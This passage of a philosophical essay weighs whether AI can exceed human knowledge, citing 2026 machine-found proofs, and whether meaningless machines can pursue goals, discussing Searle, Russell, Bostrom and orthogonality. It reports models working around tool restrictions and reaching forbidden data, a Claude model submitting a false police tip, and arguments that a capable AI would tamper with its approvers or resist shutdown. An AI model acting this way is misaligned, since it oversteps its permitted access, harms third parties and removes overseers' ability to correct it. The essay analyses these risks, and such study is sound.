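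Language models fit Turing's proposal better than Lovelace's description, since nobody knows how to write down the rules by which they work. But they learn mostly from people, which leads to a new form of the objection, that they cannot go beyond what people know.

### The argument from borrowed meaning

1. A language model borrows all its meanings from text that people wrote.
2. A system can only recombine the meanings it has borrowed.
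3. So what people already know is the ceiling on what a language model can know.

The first premise is fairly safe for a model trained only on text. Philosophers who think a model's words get their reference from human speakers would accept it.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues describe AI models as efficient imitation engines and as "cultural technologies" that help people pass on what others have learned (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023, *Imitation versus Innovation*). They compared models with children on tasks that call for innovation. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Rulers and compasses usually go together, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object more often than the models of the time did. The researchers also tested whether models could discover new causal relationships, as children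 do by trying things out. They concluded that machines may need more than huge amounts of language and images to do what a child can.

Those models are now old, and the paper's subtitle ends with "(yet)". The comparison with cultural technologies has held up better. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extended it to markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). But markets are an awkward example for anyone arguing that such technologies can't go beyond human knowledge. A price can combine scraps of information from thousands of traders, so people can learn something from it that none of the traders knew.

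Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management, argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that a model predicts from past data, while people can form a theory that conflicts with most of the data and then look for new evidence. They imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Asked whether the earth moves, it would answer no, because the great majority of its texts put the earth at rest. Their main historical example is the Wright brothers, who thought people could fly at a time when many experts did not. The brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

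Many people around 1900 had unorthodox ideas about flight, and most of those ideas were wrong, so testing in a wind tunnel mattered as much as theory. A machine that could only repeat the majority view in 1633 would have placed the Earth at the center of the universe, but one that could propose unpopular ideas and test them might have corrected that error.

### Learning without a human teacher

The second premise is true if "recombine" is defined broadly enough. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from a short list of axioms, and a proof only combines them according to fixed rules. Yet mathematicians who know the axioms still do not know most of the theorems. So the conclusion follows only if recombining can never take a system far beyond what people have already worked out.

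Even a pure imitator can sometimes beat the people it imitates. Suppose three chess players each find the best move 60 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. The majority will find it with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

and a larger group will do better still. A model that learns what players usually do can benefit in the same way, because their individual blunders partly cancel out. This works only if people make different mistakes. It would not have helped in 1633.

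A stronger reply is that machines can learn from corrections that no person wrote. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned chess without seeing a single human game. Its programmers gave it the rules and a network with random connections, and it played against itself. In each position, the network gives every legal move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and predicts the result of the game as a number $v$ between −1, a loss, and 1, a win. A search then looks several moves ahead and produces better probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ends, its actual result is $z$. Apart from a small term that keeps the connections from becoming too strong, training adjusts the network to reduce

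$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first part is large when the network's prediction of the result was far off. If it predicted 0.6 and then lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, while a prediction of −0.5 would have given 0.25. The second part is large when the network's initial assessment of the moves differs from what the search found. Although people invented chess, every correction to the network comes from the rules and the search.

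Silver and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, which a critic could say had only skill. They searched for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They threw out patterns that human games could account for equally well, and kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions. Then they tested four top grandmasters on positions that illustrated these patterns and showed them AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better when tested again on new positions.

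Four players is a very small sample, and practice may explain part of the gain. Still, people who had studied chess since childhood seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that was missing from the human games. Schut and colleagues conclude that such knowledge goes beyond what people had but that people can still grasp it. This result holds whether or not the concepts meant anything to AlphaZero.

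A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, much as it can check a chess game against the rules. People or machines can write these proofs, and developers can reward a model for a proof that passes, even if no mathematician has ever seen one like it.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Until September, the results were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried the system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on 36.

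**The Navier–Stokes equations** describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a solution in which it does. Fluid that starts at rest forms a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and stretching. The terms of the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth and the energy stays finite. An OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours.

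Around 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once and found the solution about 88 hours after the effort began. If all of them had run the whole time, that would be about a century of continuous work. The agents came up with the ideas, but OpenAI's staff decided where to concentrate the effort. Staff chose the problem and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also had a coding tool collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

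**The Exponential Time Hypothesis** concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains it with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one must be in its named position. The puzzle is to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or show that none exists. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each further switch doubles the number. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT also grows exponentially, whatever the method. Under their hypothesis, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that solving a puzzle with $n$ switches takes at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case.

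OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. The algorithm has no practical use, because it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ switches or rules, a number with 39,457 digits, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. But the hypothesis was about what is possible in principle, so the algorithm still refutes it. Lean verified the result, and Szeider confirmed that the statement checked in Lean expresses what OpenAI intended, though with a somewhat weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

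People did much of the work of making the result understandable. OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to organise experts who could make sense of this one, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许, they worked without pay, and Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team released a clearer one alongside it. People had less to do with the discovery. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of its models had independently found the core of such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

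**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** compares quantum computers with ordinary ones. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and wants to read as few of them as possible. The probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial $p$ in the bits, with a degree $d$ no more than twice the number of reads. The conjecture is that some bit always has a substantial influence on this polynomial:

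$$\max_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(p) \geq \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{d}\right)^{C}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the answer varies between strings, $\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)$ measures how much it changes on average when bit $i$ flips, and $C$ is a constant. If this is true, an ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit, and the answer soon becomes nearly certain for most strings. Quantum computers would therefore be unable to answer such questions with exponentially fewer reads.

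An AI system has proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, though people posed the conjecture and built the system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had worked on the underlying question since about 1999. He recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof in 2019 but retracted it after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run in early November. The proof was verified in Lean, and Aaronson has since written that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

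**The Riemann hypothesis**, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and it is equivalent to a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be:

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| \leq C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

$\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of that number, and $C$ is a constant. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. In the summer, Anthropic had set Claude the Riemann hypothesis as a challenge. Claude failed, but raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent.

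On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than a year and a half to read at a line a second for eight hours a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof rests on only three standard axioms. In the weak sense, then, the whole proof is a recombination of things people already had, yet it settled a question they had failed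 to answer for more than 160 years.

Alpöge contributed more to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis than people did to the other proofs. In an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says he had two quite different ideas combined in a simplified setting and found the right situation in which to repeat the trick. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide.

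### New proofs and new concepts

These four results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines cannot go beyond what people already know. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that models fail on what is missing from their training, since no training text contained these proofs. Defenders of the first view might narrow their claim and say that machines can find new proofs but not new concepts.

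The Riemann proof cannot settle this yet. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of astonishing suggestions, and he describes one. An older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, for a related problem, relies on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expects that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. But experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of Alpöge's sketch, and one takes the result seriously only because Lean accepts it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the full argument at 60,000 pages, though Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively.

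Other proofs were easier to learn from. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. The original must therefore have contained an idea that people could extract. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from a boundary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that proof, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". Together with AlphaZero's chess concepts, these proofs are fairly good evidence that machines can find ideas as well as answers.

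People still chose the questions, and some of those questions were achievements in themselves. Impagliazzo and Paturi's hypothesis shaped their field for almost 30 years even though it turned out to be false. A checker can confirm a proof within hours, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a conjecture will be fruitful, so machines have much less to train on when learning to choose questions. If they remained poor at it, they would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains of interest. This gap would be much smaller than the argument from borrowed meaning implies, because people could keep choosing the questions.

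### Disputes over credit

Some mathematicians question whether the machines found everything themselves. Tristan Buckmaster had been working with Alpöge on breakdowns in fluid equations. In Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI admits that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort and that they were first to solve the Euler equations with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before publication. OpenAI initially wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

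If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of machine originality, and OpenAI's account of the agents' ideas is incomplete. But the two sides' Euler results differ, since OpenAI's agents solved the case without any outside force. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI for a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which they released on the same day as the Riemann proof.

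Biologists have had a similar dispute. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

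Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people, as Lovelace did. But the mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, observed of an earlier OpenAI result that a model can use people's difficult mathematics and still reach a solution for which no person should get the credit. Human mathematicians also build on other people's work.

### Fields without automatic checking

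The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers much of science and engineering, but most tests take longer than checking a proof in Lean. For example, as of early October, nobody knew what the new enzyme system does, and finding out takes laboratory work.

Slow tests limit how much faster research can go. If a fraction $f$ of a project is thinking, and a machine does the thinking $s$ times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

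$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and a year of experiments. A machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast cuts the two years to just over one, so the project speeds up only about twofold. Pure mathematics needs almost no experiments, so it would get nearly the full speed-up. Better thinking could reduce the number of experiments needed, and robots could run more of them at once. Even so, a forecast based on the pace of progress in mathematics may predict medical advances years too early.

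Many decisions in politics and management have no decisive test. Developers can train a model on people's ratings instead. This again limits how far the model can go beyond human knowledge, but less than the argument from borrowed meaning predicts, because people often recognise a good idea that they could never have thought of. A negotiator does this when someone else proposes the compromise that ends a dispute. But raters may mark down a proposal that is good for reasons they cannot follow, and training will then push the model back towards what people already find convincing.

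## Whether a machine without meaning could pursue goals

A machine with better ideas than any person could still be harmless if it only answered questions. Bostrom and others worry that a superintelligence would also act, and that its goals would conflict with ours. Searle thinks computers will never act against us, because they have no goals. His Chinese room argument relies on the same view of computers, but it doesn't limit what they can do, whereas this is a prediction about what they will do.

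### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle made this argument in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of *Superintelligence* and another book in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. He grants that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, it does not matter whether it is conscious. But in a passage that MIRI quotes, he says that if we are worried about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real. The argument runs:

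1. A computer could set out on its own to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So computers will not set out on their own to destroy us.

Searle thinks computers can be dangerous. He finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise.

A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says Searle supports his view of computers by comparing a spell-checker with human thought. The commenter objects that this comparison cannot show that every possible program lacks psychological states.

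Even if Searle is right about consciousness, whether his conclusion is reassuring depends on what "set out to destroy us" means. If it means acting on a conscious intention, the argument works, but computers might still destroy us without one. If it means acting in ways that reliably lead to our destruction, the first premise is doubtful, since viruses have killed hundreds of millions of people without any motives.

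The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, also thinks that dangerous AI would need real intentions. In his Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he says that worrying about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years is a mistake. He argues that a malevolent machine would need an intent to do something and an understanding of people's goals, and that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, provides neither. He calls the Roomba perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world. When dirt rattles in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down, but it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. In a later video quoted by The Robot Report, he says that no AI system has "any intentionality".

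Brooks is making a prediction about engineering, while Searle's claim is about what computers can do in principle. Part of Brooks's prediction now looks too cautious. In 2014 he wrote that nobody was really trying to give a robot like the Roomba a broad understanding of the world, but people now use language models to control humanoid robots. That does not make the robots malevolent, but the more important question is whether a machine has to be malevolent to be dangerous.

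### Harm without malice

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is conscious. A driverless car can run someone over without hating them, which is why Google put so much work into making its cars safe. Hibbard also describes two ways a machine could go wrong while pursuing a goal. It could distort its own observations so that things appear to be going well, or it could change whatever approves its actions, including people if they supply the approval.

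Rob Bensinger's 2015 reply to Searle and Brooks for MIRI cites the firm Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. The software efficiently did something its programmers had not intended. Bensinger also compares a powerful AI to an invasive species, which can wipe out its competitors without hating them.

The Hedgehog Review (2014) quotes a passage in which Searle counts an artificial heart as a real pump because it moves blood. By that test the software's trades were real, since they moved the firm's money. This answers an objection Searle could raise, that the software only simulated trading.

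Knight Capital's loss shows that a machine can do great harm without a motive, but not that machines pursue goals. The software did nothing to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom worries about a system that would overcome such attempts to stop it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why one might. In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, Russell says the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By this he means decisions that serve the objective people gave the system. That objective may omit something people care about, and a system that is good at its task will often push whatever is omitted to an extreme.

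Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of staff time a week, and a program divides it between $x$ hours of appointments and $y$ hours of follow-up calls. The clinic tells the program to maximise appointments. But patients need both, and the benefit to them is

$$x \times y, \qquad \text{where } x + y = 100$$

An even split of the 100 hours would give a benefit of 50 × 50 = 2,500. A mediocre program that fits in 70 hours of appointments gives 70 × 30 = 2,100. A better one fits in 95 hours and gives 95 × 5 = 475, and a perfect one fits in 100 and gives nothing. So once appointments take up more than half the time, the patients do worse as the program gets better at its task.

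A real clinic would notice and change the instruction. Russell also argues that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent that change. It would try to keep running and to acquire resources because both would help it succeed. As Russell puts it elsewhere, a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The system would need to take its own shutdown into account when planning, which Knight Capital's software did not do, but it would not need to fear death.

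In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion and shows that Searle's own concessions count against his conclusion. Searle admits that a computer might in principle reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour. Such a computer would need internal states that played the same role as the person's desires, which Häggström calls "z-desires", with a "z" for zombie. People can form new desires, including a desire to wipe out humanity, so Searle must either accept that the computer could form the corresponding z-desires or withdraw his admission.

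Chess programs already develop aims that nobody gave them, which counts against an objection Searle might make, that a person would still have to program the harmful aim. Through self-play, a program may come to value having both rooks on the same file in certain positions. It will then manoeuvre to get them there, and the effect on its opponent is the same even if this is only a z-desire.

### Goals in a thin sense

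These replies require a definition of "goal" that does not involve consciousness or meaning. In this minimal sense, a system has a goal if it reliably brings about a certain outcome despite varied obstacles.

A thermostat only just qualifies as pursuing a goal. It keeps a room at 20 degrees on cold nights and when somebody opens a window, but it can only turn the heating on or off, so if the boiler breaks, it has no other way to warm the room. Deep Blue won games against the best human opposition, using lines of play nobody had planned for it, but it could deal only with obstacles on the board. It considered only chess moves, none of which could have stopped someone from unplugging it.

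A current software agent can handle a much wider range of obstacles. If its first attempt to repair a fault fails the tests, it tries another. If it lacks a tool, it may write one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats the complexity of a system's goals as a matter of degree, and suggests estimating it by how long people need to do the tasks the system can reliably complete. METR's task lengths therefore also roughly measure how complex a goal an agent can pursue.

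*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the thin sense more exact, using Dennett's idea that crediting something with goals is a way of predicting it. The measure compares predictions of a system's choices that assume a goal with predictions that treat every option as equally likely. In simplified form, if there are $n$ options and the first method gave probability $p$ to the one that the system chose, the choice adds

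$$\log_2 p - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n} = \log_2 (p\,n) \text{ bits}$$

A thermostat has two options. If the goal of 20 degrees predicts its choice with certainty, that choice adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit to the total. Suppose Deep Blue has 32 legal moves, and an expert who assumes it is trying to win gives probability ½ to the move it makes. That move adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A program that moved at random would average no more than zero bits a move. The total grows with the number of choices made, so a thermostat that decides once a minute could add 1,440 bits a day, compared with 160 for a 40-move game of chess at 4 bits a move. A high total therefore does not mean that a goal is sophisticated or dangerous.

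*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This resembles Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer. Even a thermostat shows the difficulty, since its goal might be to keep the room at 20 degrees or only to keep its own sensor there. Both descriptions fit its behavior until someone puts a candle under the sensor, which keeps the heating off while the room freezes.

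The objection does not make a machine any safer. People who disagree about how to describe a thermostat's goal still agree about whether the room is cold. If several descriptions of a system's goal fit everything it has done so far, nobody can be sure what it will do in a new situation, which is a reason for more caution.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that got around deliberate restrictions, either by working around limits on their tools or by reaching data they were not supposed to have. The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

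The same report covered a mistake involving a police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a Claude model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost three months later.

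This fits Russell's description better than Searle's. The model followed its instructions, but these apparently did not rule out tasks with consequences for real people. Nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead the police. The workarounds are better evidence of thin goals, because the models kept pursuing the same outcome after someone had blocked the usual way of reaching it. But those goals came from tasks that people had set, and Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Bostrom's worst scenarios involve a lasting goal that a machine would defend against everyone, and the workarounds are not evidence of such a goal.

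### Two senses of intelligence

Someone can accept that machines have thin goals and still think that a superintelligence would not pursue terrible ones. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual case for danger as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
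3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

The second premise is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, the kind people have, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If they are right, the argument for danger changes the sense of "intelligence" partway through, just as an argument about machines might change the sense of "meaning".

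They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. People can also question their final goals. Someone whose upbringing had taught her to care only about paperclips could think it over and decide to care about something else.

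Müller and Cannon then ask which kind of intelligence a dangerous machine would have. A program that considers only moves in the game of Go is no threat to humanity. To become one, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They find it arbitrary to assume that a program capable of such thoughts could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

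Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could consider whether it had the right goal, but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and until it changed its goal, its only standard would be the current one. If its goal was making paperclips and it considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would ask which choice would lead to more paperclips. It would usually keep its goal, but it might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it changed its goal, and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

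Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "bad" means only "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone would not be bad if the number of wins stayed the same. If "bad" means "causes more suffering", the machine could agree that killing everyone would be bad and still have no reason to care.

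Häggström admits that his reply assumes a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. That assumption would be wrong if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Even a 50% chance that they are would at most halve the risk, and might reduce it by less, since the true morality might not favour keeping humans alive.

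Häggström's argument is logically stronger than Müller and Cannon's. They give good reasons to think that a superintelligence could question its goals, but the case for danger requires only that it might question them and still keep them. People do this too, as when a tobacco executive understands every argument against selling cigarettes and continues to sell them.

However, the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence and a terrible goal can go together. How likely this is depends on how people build the machines. A language model does not start with one fixed goal, such as making paperclips, and the human writing it learns from includes arguments about right and wrong. Learning from these arguments might make it respond to moral reasons, or only make it good at producing them when asked. Neither Häggström's thought experiments nor the distinction between two kinds of intelligence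 can show which will happen.

The hope that a superintelligence would reason its way to better goals is also hard to reconcile with Searle's view. If computers understand nothing, they do not understand why killing people is wrong. Someone who agrees with Searle therefore has one less reason to expect a superintelligence to restrain itself.

### Blame, welfare and the value of the future

Häggström (2016) points out in *Can a robot be conscious?* that robots affect us only through their outward behaviour. Some moral questions still depend on whether robots have an inner life.

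One question is whether anyone can blame a machine. Müller and Cannon mention two standard conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The person should have known the relevant facts, and must have been able to respond to reasons for and against the action, including moral reasons. A machine with only thin goals might change its behaviour when someone gives it a reason. But if Searle is right, it never knows anything, so blaming it would make no more sense than blaming a thermostat. After the false tip, the Philadelphia police said that technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information, and did not blame the model.

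Another question is whether people can wrong a machine. MIRI says that discovering an AI was conscious would not necessarily change its effects on people, but they would then have to consider its well-being. Switching off a system that has thin goals and no experiences stops it from reaching an outcome, but this is not bad for the system. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a language model's internal states can refer to things even if the model understands and feels nothing. That kind of meaning would not be enough to make cruelty to the model possible.

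The largest question is whether a future run by machines would be worth anything. Bostrom leaves consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence, but in a passage Müller and Cannon quote, he says consciousness "might matter greatly" for some moral questions. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, he imagines a society with astonishing technology and a booming economy but nobody left to enjoy them, which he calls a Disneyland without children. Its factories and laboratories could outperform ours by every measure forecasters use.

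Bostrom also considers what a superintelligence should do if pleasure were the only thing that mattered. As Häggström recounts, it would have reason to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second. That would include human brains, since they are not good at producing pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium. But if the hedonium consisted of computers running programs, and Searle is right about computers, those galaxies would contain no pleasure.
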